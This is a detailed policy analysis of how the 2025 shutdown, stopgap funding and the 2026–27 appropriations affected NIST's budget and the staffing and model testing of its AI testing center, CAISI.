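In its public notice about the lapse, the Department of Commerce promised that national security functions "critical to safeguarding the nation" would remain operational. But the clause for CAISI did not rely on national security or on the emergency exception for life and property. Even an urgent test would have needed some other legal ground to continue if it depended entirely on the new fiscal year's appropriation.

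The clause could have covered several kinds of money, the largest being carryover in NIST's laboratory account. The Department of Commerce's 2023 plan exempted work with "a resource other than current year annual appropriations", which plainly includes money left over from earlier years. The 2025 clause dropped "current year", so a strict reader could take it to exclude any money that Congress had provided in an annual act, even in an earlier year.

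Another part of the same plan makes that strict reading unlikely. The Census Project's *Commerce Department Shares Government Shutdown Plans for Census Bureau* (2025) shows that the plan let the Census Bureau use "carryover balances" to prepare a trial run of the 2030 census. The bureau could open regional offices, begin recruiting field staff and keep developing its computer systems, but it had to stop collecting data for the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households. The department thus treated carryover as lawful to spend during a lapse and chose which project would benefit.

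CAISI might also have had money from other agencies. The 2023 plan allowed NIST programs that relied on outside fees or interagency agreements to continue, and gave disaster investigations as the example. By the same reasoning, if a defense or intelligence agency had paid NIST for a model evaluation before October, that work could have continued. It is unclear whether any such agreement existed, and there is no sign that developers pay CAISI for tests.

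Another possible source of funding is the $4.3 million that NIST received from the General Services Administration in fiscal 2025, apparently for the AI institute. NIST could use it only to help agencies evaluate AI, the purpose of the award, and may already have spent some or all of it.

At its base funding of $11 million a year, CAISI needed about $1.3 million to operate for 43 days. If the money from the General Services Administration was still unspent, it would have covered that more than three times over.

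An exempt evaluation would also have needed working computers and an open building. The 2023 plan kept on support staff whose absence would prevent or seriously damage a funded program, including people in information security, contracts and building access. If the 2025 plan did the same, a handful of evaluators could have kept working while the institute was mostly empty.

It is unclear how much testing they did. The words "certain" and "may" left the decision to officials, and NIST's budget documents have no separate figure for the center's work during the lapse. A notice on NIST's website gave examples of programs whose pages would still be updated, and CAISI was not one of them. That is weak evidence, because the list was not meant to be complete and CAISI can give a developer its findings without publishing them.

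The center may have been short of staff during the shutdown, as well as lacking permission to work. Axios reported that many of its employees had lost their jobs earlier in 2025.

### Five weeks of leftover money

NIST carried $81.0 million of unspent laboratory money into fiscal 2026. At the previous year's rate of spending, the money would have lasted 35 days and run out on 4 November, eight days before the lapse ended.

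NIST could probably have used this money legally, because it came from full-year acts and not from a short CR. NIST's budget tables also show that none of the balance expired on 30 September and that NIST planned to commit all of it during fiscal 2026, which is consistent with Congress having made the money available until spent. The Census Bureau's exemption is further evidence that the department accepted that such money could be used during a shutdown.

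The leftover money would have lasted longer if NIST had spent it only on salaries. The laboratories had 2,218 full-time equivalents, and at $238,000 a year each, their pay and benefits for 43 days would have come to about $62 million. That would have left $19 million for electricity, supplies and urgent contracts. On paper, NIST could therefore have kept every laboratory employee at work for the whole lapse, though many would have had little money for experiments.

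The balance was spread unevenly among NIST's programs. Subtracting a program's 2026 appropriation from the amount it planned to obligate that year gives an estimate of its share. For core measurement work, the table also leaves out $1.5 million that came from the Department of Justice.

| Laboratory program | Leftover money ($ millions) | Days it would last at the 2025 rate | Last day covered |
|---|---|---|---|
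| AI | 14.0 | 134 | 11 February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity and communications | 13.5 | 39 | 8 November 2025 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 4.2 | 36 | 5 November |
| Core measurement research and services | 37.7 | 35 | 4 November |
| Exploratory research | 2.3 | 33 | 2 November |
| Quantum science | 3.7 | 22 | 22 October |
| Biotechnology | 2.2 | 20 | 20 October |
| Neutron research | 2.3 | 14 | 14 October |
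| Disaster resilience and fire | 0.6 | 4 | 4 October |

AI was the only program with enough leftover money to last through the shutdown, and it had three times what it needed. This calculation relies on a budget that NIST wrote months later, and managers may have divided the money differently in October. Still, the AI program had obligated only three-quarters of its fiscal 2025 appropriation, so a large reserve is not surprising.

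NIST may have been keeping some of the leftover money for contracts and grants. For AI, quantum science and biotechnology together, it planned to raise spending on outside services from $8.6 million in fiscal 2025 to $62.7 million in 2026, and grants from $11.6 million to $27.5 million. New appropriations would have paid for much of this. If NIST had spent the leftover money on salaries in October, it could not have been sure that the next appropriation would replace it.

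That was less risky than it looks. Furloughed employees normally get back pay once Congress provides new money, so NIST would have paid its staff for October either way. If it had paid them from carryover, the new appropriation would not have had to cover their back pay, and that money could have gone to the delayed contracts. NIST would have spent about the same amount over the year and gotten six more weeks of work. This assumes that Congress would eventually provide a normal full-year budget, but in October 2025 the President was asking for a 28 percent cut.

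NIST also faced practical obstacles to using leftover money. OMB has to release it again at the start of each fiscal year, so NIST could not simply keep spending it. Nobody knew how long the lapse would last, and it would have been hard to explain why AI researchers could work until February while their colleagues in fire research went home after four days.

None of these obstacles seems large enough to have stopped a $1.3 million program that the department had expressly allowed to continue. If CAISI did pause its tests, the lapse prompted the pause, but the size of the reserve suggests that officials could have kept at least the most urgent tests running.

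### The suspended tests

The clearest losses at NIST in the 2025 shutdown were in its testing services. In earlier shutdowns, the most visible disruption was at its neutron reactor, but in autumn 2025 the reactor was still out of service for repairs, so there were no visiting researchers to turn away.

NIST runs the best-known public tests of face and iris recognition software. Developers send in algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the developers haven't seen and publishes the results. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*, NIST suspended three of these programs for the whole shutdown, and it processed no submissions and answered no questions. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation measures how well software matches faces, the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers tasks such as estimating a person's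 age, and IREX tests iris recognition.

The freeze was a commercial problem for the companies, many of which time product launches and sales campaigns to new NIST rankings because buyers treat the rankings as independent proof of accuracy. A company that had improved its software in September could not show customers a new ranking in October. A company already ranked near the top may have benefited, since no competitor could overtake it.

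Companies can therefore keep selling their products while a public test is halted, but buyers have to rely on old results and the sellers' own claims. The same would be true of AI models, though their developers have less reason to wait for a test. Face recognition companies have some reason to wait because they want a NIST ranking. A frontier AI developer has less to gain commercially from a CAISI test, which may find faults and delay a launch. It is more likely to release its model without the test than to hold it back until NIST reopens, and several models did come out during the lapse.

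Other users could work around the closure. On 30 September, hours before the shutdown, Crouzier (2025) warned in *NOTICE* that a NIST tool for validating health data messages might go offline and that nobody would be there to answer users' questions. He had not yet been told whether the server would stay on. But users could run the tool on their own computers, and the notice linked to the installation files. A shutdown does less harm to a test that anyone can run than to one that relies on secret images or NIST's own staff.

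CAISI's published test methods and software remain usable when the center is closed. A developer or an outside laboratory can run them, but the results then lack the government's independence. Tests that use classified knowledge, or a version of a model with its safeguards removed, depend on the particular people who have permission to do them.

NIST's notice listed the National Vulnerability Database among the programs excepted from the shutdown. NIST did not update most of its other web pages or reply to questions sent through its online forms. A company could therefore look up a known security flaw but could not ask NIST how to apply its security guidance.

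The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's main civilian cyber defense agency, could not easily fill the gap. It too planned to keep only about a third of its staff, according to Friedman.

### How the Energy Department kept going longer

The Department of Energy, one of CAISI's partners in national security testing, is an example of what an agency can do with carryover funds when it chooses to use them. Its *Lapse Plan Summary Overview* (2025) divided the department's staff as follows.

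| Department of Energy staff on 1 October 2025 | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Paid from money other than annual appropriations | 4,103 |
| Kept for the President's constitutional duties | 29 |
| Kept to protect life and property | 1,575 |
| To be furloughed under the plan | about 8,100 |

More than 70 percent of the people it planned to keep were exempt because of their funding, compared with 15 percent in the Department of Commerce's 2023 plan.

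Even the furloughs in the plan were not supposed to start at once. A lapse of five days or less would cause "no disruption", according to Barber's *DOE can keep running for up to five days before big changes* (2025), because the Department of Energy had historically had enough money left from earlier appropriations. On 26 September the department told its contractors and grant recipients that it expected to continue "for the immediate future" on carryover funds, which would vary in amount from office to office (University of Colorado Boulder, *Federal Agency Communications*, 2025). Officials would monitor each contract and scale back or stop the work when its money ran low.

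The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had not furloughed anyone by 10 October. *NNSA to use essential—but unpaid—workers to keep weapons stockpile safe* (2025), in Nuclear News, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the agency was using its "full range of budgetary and contractual authorities" to keep operating. On 20 October, almost three weeks into the shutdown, the NNSA furloughed about 1,400 employees, some 80 percent of its federal workforce, and kept about 400. *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025), also in Nuclear News, reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called this unprecedented in the agency's 25 years.

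The NNSA's contractors kept working longer than its federal staff. Private companies and other organizations run its laboratories and factories under large contracts, and the government had committed money to these before the lapse. Salem (2025) reported in *NNSA furloughs 80% of workforce, focus on keeping Pantex and Y-12 open* that the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which processes uranium for weapons, was still fully operational on 2025 money when the furloughs began. A source told Salem that Y-12 and the Pantex plant would run out of money first. Los Alamos National Laboratory had funds to continue, according to *NNSA issues its first-ever shutdown furloughs* (2025) in FYI, a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics.

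But the contractors had very little federal supervision. The furloughs took about 150 people from the offices that oversee Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and left seven at each site. Any decision that needed a federal signature would have had to go through the remaining staff.

Several Democrats in Congress demanded that the NNSA cancel the furloughs. They asked why furloughs were necessary now when the agency had never furloughed staff in an earlier shutdown. The comparison is a little unfair, because the NNSA had never before had to operate for so long on leftover money. The 2013 lapse lasted only 16 days, and the Energy Department already had its full-year appropriation during the 35-day lapse of 2018–19.

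Other institutions ran out of money at different times. The Smithsonian Institution, which operates research centers as well as museums, exhausted its operating funds on 12 October, according to Scientific American's *Government Shutdown Leaves Scientists in Limbo*. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory had already received enough to last until the end of the year. These dates depended more on how much money each institution had and who employed its staff than on how important its work was.

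NIST was in a weaker position than the NNSA in one way, because federal employees do most of its research and it cannot commit their salaries months in advance, as an agency can commit money to a contract. NIST still had enough leftover laboratory money to last 35 days at the normal rate of spending, well past the date when the NNSA began its furloughs, but it started furloughing researchers almost immediately. This difference seems to come more from the Energy Department's habit of running on reserves for as long as possible than from the law.

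The comparison also suggests that NIST could protect urgent AI tests from a future lapse by signing and fully funding a contract with an outside laboratory before the deadline. The terms would have to let the work proceed without daily federal approval. Such a contract might not protect work that needs federal buildings or staff. In October 2025, NASA told its grant recipients that they could continue while their money lasted only if they did not need NASA buildings or staff. A contractor testing an unreleased model might still need CAISI to arrange access with the developer, so NIST would have to settle that beforehand.

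### Dismissals during the lapse

A shutdown requires agencies to stop unfunded work but not to abolish jobs, and the Trump administration decided to do both. In the week before the lapse, OMB told agencies to consider permanent layoffs in programs that had no other funding and were "not consistent with the president's priorities", according to *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* (Zhang, 2025). The science agencies' updated shutdown plans did not mention layoffs, even though most came out after OMB's memo.

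The government's personnel agency decided that employees could work during the lapse if they were needed to carry out layoffs, so officials could dismiss researchers who were barred from working. Two public sector unions sued on 30 September, before the first dismissals.

By mid-October the Department of Commerce had laid off about 600 people, according to an OMB court filing described in Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025). A department official put the number at about 440 and could not explain the difference. Fewer than 40 of the people laid off were at NIST, about 1 percent of its staff. They worked for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership and the Baldrige program, which promotes good management. The President had already proposed eliminating both programs in his budget.

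That choice of targets is good evidence that policy, not the lapse in funding, determined who lost their jobs. The dismissals saved no money during the shutdown, since furloughed staff weren't being paid. Layoffs were just as uneven across other science agencies. The U.S. Geological Survey planned or issued more than 300, while NASA reported none.

People close to the department told Axios that the layoffs threatened its work on AI. They feared that the cuts would be permanent and that contractors would replace technical staff, or that the administration hoped to automate some of the work with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, lost staff who dealt with Silicon Valley. But Axios did not report any dismissals at CAISI, and the direct effect on model testing was probably small. The layoffs may have made people there more nervous about their jobs, though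 that is a guess.

A federal judge temporarily blocked the layoffs in mid-October. The Department of Commerce later posted a notice on its website about a court order delaying them at the Census Bureau, the Minority Business Development Agency and the Patent and Trademark Office. The law that ended the shutdown canceled layoffs that agencies had begun since 1 October and barred new ones until 30 January 2026.

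This protected the jobs at NIST's manufacturing program only temporarily. The President's budget for fiscal 2027 again proposed ending the program's federal funding, which would eliminate 89 positions.

### What the lapse cost

On 29 October 2025, while the government was still closed, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the economic effects of shutdowns lasting four, six and eight weeks. The six-week estimate is the closest to the actual lapse, which lasted one day longer. The office expected a six-week shutdown to reduce annualized economic growth in the last quarter of the year by 1.5 percentage points. Most of the lost output would be recovered because the government would later issue back pay and make delayed purchases, but about $11 billion would be lost permanently. The permanent loss would be $7 billion for a four-week shutdown and $14 billion for an eight-week one.

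Like the estimates for earlier shutdowns, these numbers cover the whole economy, but the figure for NIST can be roughly estimated. The plan called for furloughing 2,243 people. At $238,000 a year each, 43 days of their pay and benefits come to about $63 million. The true figure may be lower, because some people may have been called back early and the average employee may cost less than one in AI or quantum science. The $63 million is roughly what the public paid for work it didn't get. It equals almost six years of CAISI's base funding, but it isn't an extra expense, because NIST would have paid these employees anyway.

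### Reopening

Employees could return on 13 November, but a reopened agency has much to do before research is back to normal. The Department of Commerce's 2023 plan lists the main steps. Payroll staff issue back pay, and contracting officers decide which suspended contracts to restart first and whether a contractor deserves compensation for the delay. Finance staff process unpaid invoices and restore the usual spending controls. Researchers who need a new contract or purchase have to wait their turn.

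The face and iris tests also faced a backlog. In October, Biometric Update predicted that a long closure would leave NIST less time for testing and push many new results to the end of the year. The forecast was plausible because companies had kept improving their software during the six weeks when they could not submit it.

The lapse also slowed the arrival of new staff. Offices that issue identity cards to federal employees and contractors closed or cut their hours, and people without a card may be unable to enter a building or log in to a government computer. Biometric Update expected start dates for contractors to slip. Even a short delay was unhelpful to the AI testing center, which needed to recruit specialists.

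An executive order required the Department of Commerce to set up a program for exporting packages of American AI technology by 21 October, three weeks into the shutdown. CAISI had 17 tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. On 19 December it appealed for experts to help with them as federal employees, guest researchers or partners from nonprofit organizations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. The shutdown had taken up more than a quarter of the almost five months since the plan's release.

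The appeal also shows that CAISI was trying to grow within six weeks of reopening, even though NIST was operating under another short CR. NIST planned to expand its AI programs from 67 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025 to 82 in fiscal 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the shutdown drove people away, because many federal employees left at the same time for another reason. Under the deferred resignation program, many had agreed earlier in 2025 to leave by the end of September. The Energy Department's workforce fell from 15,523 to 13,812 on 1 October as these resignations took effect, a loss of 11 percent on the first day of the lapse. NASA expected to lose 306 people through the program, and the National Science Foundation expected to lose 340 through it and early retirement. Anyone who attributed the whole change in staff numbers to the shutdown would wrongly include these departures.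 The same mistake would be easy to make at NIST, where about 420 people had already left by May.

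## The 2026 appropriation, the requested increase and the December deadline

On 23 January 2026, ten weeks after the shutdown ended, NIST received its first regular appropriation in almost two years. The act's explanatory statement called for "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work, according to Federal Budget IQ. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" was for expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

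Congress therefore set a minimum for AI spending at NIST but only a maximum for CAISI. NIST could have given the center $2 million, spent the other $53 million on AI elsewhere, and still followed both instructions. Congress had set the same maximum for the center in 2024, before it signed its first testing agreements.

The Senate Appropriations Committee counted $1.25 billion for research in fields such as AI and quantum science, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget* reported a 14 percent increase in NIST's research funding, but both figures include earmarks. NIST's own laboratories got $843.9 million, slightly less than in 2025 but far more than the $707.2 million the President had requested.

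Within that total, NIST's budget shifted money between programs. Funding for AI rose from $51.0 million to $56.0 million and for quantum science from $62.0 million to $90.0 million, while core measurement work fell by $56.8 million, more than four times the cut to the laboratories as a whole. The laboratory account lost 225 positions, even though the AI program gained 12. In March 2026, Gates and Szakal explained that NIST would protect the administration's priorities and spread the reduction over its other work. Some of these shifts may have followed instructions from Congress, but they show that a program's share of the account can change considerably in a single year.

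### Two lapses that missed NIST

The government had two more funding lapses in the first half of 2026. In mid-January, agencies whose funding bills were unfinished were running on a CR that would expire on 30 January, according to Government Executive (2026). The House was late in passing a package of five more bills, which led to a four-day shutdown, according to *2026 United States federal budget*. The package gave the Department of Homeland Security only another CR, and funding for parts of that department lapsed again on 14 February. The second lapse ended on 30 April, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). It lasted about 11 weeks, the longest on record for a federal department.

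NIST stayed open through both lapses because the bill funding it until 30 September had become law a week before the January deadline. If the bill had been delayed another eight days, NIST would probably have lost its funding in the first lapse. Nothing suggests that AI testing influenced the order in which Congress finished the bills.

CISA, the government's cyber defense agency, did not have this protection because it belongs to Homeland Security. It is unclear how much of its work stopped. If it again kept only about a third of its staff, as it had planned to do in 2025, it was short-staffed for 11 weeks while CAISI had its full budget. CAISI leads a task force on national security testing that includes Homeland Security, so the shortage could have affected joint work, but it isn't known whether any tests suffered.

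### The spending plan

NIST still needed an approved spending plan to divide its 2026 money among programs. The plan was under executive review on 27 March, when Gates and Szakal gave a budget update, and was still under review on 16 June, 144 days after the President signed the act on 23 January. The slides from those two dates don't explain the delay. Late appropriations can't explain it either, since the act had already fixed NIST's total.

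The volume of earmarks may be one reason the 2026 plan was late. The 2026 act sent $663.2 million through NIST's accounts to outside projects, and these earmarks had to be processed. But the 2025 plan was also late, even though the full-year CR for that year contained no earmarks, so they can't be the whole explanation.

The administration may instead have been slow to approve the plan because it disagreed with the budget. It had little reason to hurry, since the plan gave the laboratories $136.7 million more than it had requested and spent $175 million on a manufacturing program it wanted to end. The subtitle of the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026), "Signed, Sealed… Will It Be Delivered?", suggests that some observers already doubted in February that agencies would receive everything Congress had enacted. This explanation is plausible but unproven.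 The review may simply have been slow because NIST was moving so much money between programs.

The delay left NIST less time for new contracts. NIST did not lose its laboratory money, which stays available until spent, and it presumably kept paying its existing staff. NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million on AI in fiscal 2026. If the program spent at its 2025 pace until mid-June, it would have committed about $27 million by then and would have had to commit the other $43 million in 106 days, at nearly four times the earlier pace. In that case, it would probably end the year with a good deal of money unspent.

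### How large an increase NIST requested

For fiscal 2027, NIST requested $16.053 million and 34 positions for CAISI on top of a base of $11 million, "for a total effort of $27 million". Gates and Szakal's slides show the center growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The slides are higher because they include $947,000 that NIST added to its whole AI program to cover rising costs. Most of that program's existing work is outside CAISI, so the more accurate figure is probably about $27 million. The gap is small, and the calculations below use $28.0 million because it is the rounder and more generous number.

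The $11.0 million base for CAISI is harder to reconcile with the $10 million ceiling that Congress set. NIST's 2026 budget for AI was also $1 million above the $55 million floor. NIST may have added $1 million from its general laboratory funds and read the ceiling as covering only the money that Congress had set aside. The $11.0 million might also include a share of overhead. NIST's budget documents don't explain the difference.

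About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That phrase shows how a budget can set a testing center's political direction as well as its size.

NIST also forecast how many reports on frontier models CAISI would publish each fiscal year.

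| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The center's budget would grow by about 150 percent, while its published output would double in the first year. The increase could still be worth the money, because new staff take time to become productive and the count of published reports leaves out the confidential findings that CAISI gives to developers, which may be the most useful result of a test before release. Without the increase, NIST expected to publish about one report every three months, which implies that the existing budget can support some testing.

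The 34 new employees would cost $5.1 million in pay and benefits in 2027, while NIST was still filling the posts, and about $6.8 million in a full year.

### What Congress did with the request

The House committee's bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million. That is $119 million below the 2026 level and $4 million below the request, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. If NIST received that amount and still raised CAISI's funding to $28.0 million, its other laboratory work would lose about 16 percent of its funding.

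The Senate committee planned to consider its version on 4 June but postponed the meeting. Kuo (2026), in *Washington Update*, wrote that a dispute over a "weaponization fund" at the Department of Justice was believed to be one reason. The same bill funds the Justice Department and NIST, so a dispute about one can delay funding for the other. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections.

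The summary in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, lists a total of $1.1 billion for NIST and no figure for CAISI. If the $1.1 billion excludes earmarks and the Senate kept manufacturing programs and building repairs at their 2026 levels, about $760 million would be left for the laboratories. That would be more than the House committee proposed but about 10 percent less than in 2026. Rounding alone could change the estimate by $50 million in either direction. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports research in AI and quantum science at NIST and two other science agencies.

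In spring 2026, House members asked appropriators to fund NIST's AI work and CAISI in full (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)). On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said it was important that the center be "adequately funded" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

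An authorization sets how much a program may receive but doesn't provide any money, so CAISI would still need an appropriation even if Obernolte's bill became law. The $20 million is $7 million to $8 million less than NIST's request, so the center's supporters did not all agree on its size.

### The cost of the CR to CAISI

Congress had not settled these differences when fiscal 2027 began. In July the House passed its first version of the CR by 220 to 205, according to fedbudgetguy in *Appropriations News* (2026). Democrats opposed it, and the Senate prepared its own version. The House "easily cleared" the final CR on 1 September, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). Lawmakers wanted to avoid a funding fight before the midterm elections.

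The CR continued CAISI's existing budget instead of the larger one NIST had requested. The table applies OMB's formula for short CRs to both amounts, in millions of dollars.

| If the CR lasts until | Days | At $11.0 million a year | At $28.0 million a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | 72 | 2.17 | 5.52 | 3.35 |
| 28 February 2027 | 151 | 4.55 | 11.58 | 7.03 |
| 31 March 2027 | 182 | 5.48 | 13.96 | 8.48 |
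| 30 September 2027 | 365 | 11.00 | 28.00 | 17.00 |

These amounts are only a guide to scale, since CAISI has no account of its own. The last column also overstates the work the CR prevented. Even with a full budget on 1 October, CAISI could not have hired 34 people or signed all its new contracts that day. Congress also might never have approved the increase; it had not provided the $47.7 million the previous administration requested for AI in fiscal 2025.

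The CR limits the center's growth but should not stop its testing, because evaluating another frontier model is not a new start. The delay affects hiring most. NIST estimates that 34 posts will provide 25 full-time equivalents, which is what they would provide if every post stayed empty for about three months of the year. The table keeps that three-month vacancy and varies the date the new money becomes law. The last column also assumes that NIST waits 144 days for a spending plan, since it waited at least that long in 2026.

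| New money becomes law | Full-time equivalents in fiscal 2027 if NIST can start hiring at once | If it first waits 144 days for a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 25 | 12 |
| 11 December 2026 | 19 | 5 |
| 31 March 2027 | 9 | 0 |

On these assumptions, the center loses about six full-time equivalents in its first year because of the 72-day CR, but it would lose 13 from a 144-day wait for a spending plan even if Congress had finished on time. With both a CR until the end of March and another slow review, none of the new staff would arrive before fiscal 2028. NIST may be able to advertise some posts without waiting for the plan, so the last column is a pessimistic estimate. But even if Congress finishes early, hiring evaluators could still be slow if the executive branch takes months to decide how NIST may spend the money.

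### What NIST could move internally

NIST could try to expand CAISI during the CR by spending less on its other laboratories. Three months' pay and benefits for all 34 new employees would cost about $1.7 million, less than 1 percent of what the laboratory account provides in that period. Raising CAISI to $28.0 million for the whole year would take $17 million from the other laboratories, or about 2 percent of their money. The President's request would cut their funding by much more.

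The main legal difficulty is probably the $10 million ceiling. The CR carries forward the conditions of the 2026 act, which directed agencies to follow the explanatory statement. If "up to $10,000,000" limits all the center's funding, NIST is already at or slightly over the limit and would need Congress's agreement to go much higher. If it limits only the money Congress set aside for expansion, NIST has more room. In either case, large transfers between programs normally require notice to the appropriations committees.

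NIST has more freedom with the rest of its AI program, for which Congress set a minimum but no maximum. About $45 million of the $56.0 million AI budget is outside CAISI. NIST could use some of it for computing, test methods or research that evaluators need, as long as the work belongs to another part of the institute. This would help less with tests of unreleased models, because CAISI's staff have the agreements with developers and the access that comes with them.

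The AI program as a whole did not look short of appropriated money when the CR began. Its yearly rate of $56.0 million was almost 50 percent more than the $38.2 million it managed to obligate in fiscal 2025. But NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million in 2026 by drawing on leftover funds. If it succeeded, AI spending would fall 20 percent under a flat appropriation with no leftover funds to add. If it did not, some of the leftover funds would still be available.

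### Why the other laboratories may prefer a CR

AI is the only NIST laboratory program that would grow substantially under the President's request. The table compares the 2026 amounts, which the CR continues, with that request. The amounts are in millions of dollars and leave out earmarks.

| Laboratory program | 2026 level | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 56.0 | 73.0 | +30% |
| Measurement services | 78.9 | 80.2 | +2% |
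| Cybersecurity and privacy | 88.0 | 85.0 | −3% |
| Next-generation communications | 47.2 | 43.1 | −9% |
| Neutron research | 53.3 | 45.3 | −15% |
| Advanced manufacturing | 43.4 | 35.9 | −17% |
| Disaster resilience and fire | 51.2 | 42.2 | −18% |
| Fundamental and applied measurement | 253.1 | 204.5 | −19% |
| Exploratory research | 25.4 | 20.0 | −21% |
| Quantum science | 90.0 | 62.0 | −31% |
| Biotechnology | 57.4 | 38.0 | −34% |
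| All laboratory programs | 843.9 | 729.2 | −14% |

The request would take most of these savings from contracts, grants, supplies and equipment while leaving the number of positions in each program unchanged. In biotechnology, pay and benefits for 140 full-time equivalents would cost about $33 million at the average used earlier. That would leave less than $5 million for everything else, compared with about $24 million in 2026.

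A full-year CR would therefore give CAISI $17 million less than the President requested and the rest of the laboratories about $132 million more. The comparison with the House bill is similar, since that bill gives the laboratories slightly less than the request.

NIST estimated that the laboratories needed another $14.3 million in 2027 just to continue their current work, including $5.6 million for services shared across the Department of Commerce and $3.9 million for health insurance. A full-year CR would keep funding flat, so the laboratories would have to absorb these increases, which equal about 1.7 percent of their budget. The request would cover the increases but cut programs by $129.0 million.

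A short CR may protect the laboratories only temporarily. By 11 December they would have received $166 million, about $23 million more than at the requested rate. By 31 March they would have received $421 million, or $57 million more. But this money counts toward the final appropriation, so if Congress then adopted the House figure, the whole cut would fall on the remaining six months.

Congress could continue the laboratories' funding and give CAISI a separate increase of $17 million, which would raise the account by only 2 percent. Someone who considers testing frontier models far more urgent than research on fires or materials could still prefer the request if Congress had to choose between them.

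### The anomaly list and other sources of money

An anomaly in the next CR would be the most direct way to provide that increase. If Congress extended the CR from 12 December to 31 March and raised CAISI's rate to $28.0 million, the anomaly would release about $5.1 million more over those 110 days. It could also lift the ceiling.

The White House had two opportunities in 2026 to request an anomaly for NIST. It sent Congress a list of anomalies on 20 July, before the current CR, and that CR contains none for NIST. It sent a second list on 23 November. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that this 12-page document covers 22 Pentagon programs and includes $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and more than $21 billion for submarines. The White House also requested over $2 billion to fight wildfires, $70 million to monitor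 biological threats and infectious diseases, and faster spending on air traffic control.

Neither Rosenberg nor CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* mentions NIST or CAISI in describing the list. That is some evidence that the White House left the center out, but news reports concentrate on the largest or most controversial requests. The smallest amount Rosenberg gives is four times CAISI's proposed increase, so a short entry for the center could easily have gone unreported. If the White House did leave it out, the administration was treating the increase as something that could wait for a full-year bill, even though it had requested the money.

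The Technology Modernization Fund awarded the center $10 million in 2024 but is unlikely to give it another award because the fund has little new money. It received $5 million for all agencies in 2026, and both the House and Senate bills for 2027 would provide the same amount, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

The fund's repayment rules have also become less suitable for a testing center. In February 2024 the General Services Administration set a minimum repayment of 50 percent for new awards, and in May 2025 it began to favor full repayment. An agency that replaces an expensive old computer system can repay an award from the savings, but CAISI produces no comparable savings in its own budget. Partial repayment remains possible for urgent cybersecurity or modernization projects, and a tool that helps agencies evaluate AI might qualify.

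The White House did not request new money for the fund in 2027. It instead proposed letting agencies transfer up to $100 million a year of unobligated money into the fund with OMB's approval. This might give the fund more to award, but it would also increase OMB's influence over which projects benefit.

### The position on 3 December 2026

On 3 December, eight days before the deadline, NIST was still operating under the September CR. By the end of November the House had passed three of the twelve full-year bills and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK. Another CR was the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, told reporters he had heard nobody discuss finishing the regular bills before the deadline. He expected an extension to "sometime in February or March", Trapnell reported. The White House had suggested 31 March, while Representative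 Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, preferred February.

The main threat to a deal was the war in Iran. Some Democrats said they would withhold their votes unless the CR restricted money for the war, although CBS News found no widespread support for that approach. Republicans disagreed among themselves about whether the CR should change the rules on hemp products. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass an extension alone. Bettors on Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5 percent, according to The Rio Times. The figure is only a rough guide, but it agrees with what the negotiators were telling reporters.

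Republicans will lose their majorities in both chambers on 3 January 2027. An extension beyond that date would let the new Democratic majorities decide NIST's final budget, although the President could still veto it. Neither the House committee's cut to the laboratories nor the request for CAISI would then be a good prediction of the final amount.

If the talks fail, CAISI may again need leftover money to keep working, including on urgent tests. NIST's 2027 budget request assumed that the laboratories would have none by 1 October 2026. That is doubtful because the long review of the spending plan would have left NIST with a great deal of money to commit in the last months of the fiscal year. At its current budget, the center needs about $210,000 a week, so even $1 million of usable leftover money would pay for nearly five weeks.

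## Whether budget timing explains the gaps in AI model testing

A lapse on 12 December 2026 would be NIST's second in 14 months. But CAISI's published record since October 2025 doesn't fit the view that missed budget deadlines are the main obstacle to AI testing. If they were, CAISI's output should have dropped during the 2025 lapse and the CRs, then recovered once NIST had its full-year funding.

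### Fourteen months of funding and testing

| Date | NIST's funding | Events at CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapse | No known model evaluation |
| 12 December 2025 | CR | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 23 January 2026 | Full-year act becomes law | None |
| April 2026 | Full-year act | Collin Burns becomes director and leaves within days; Chris Fall succeeds him |
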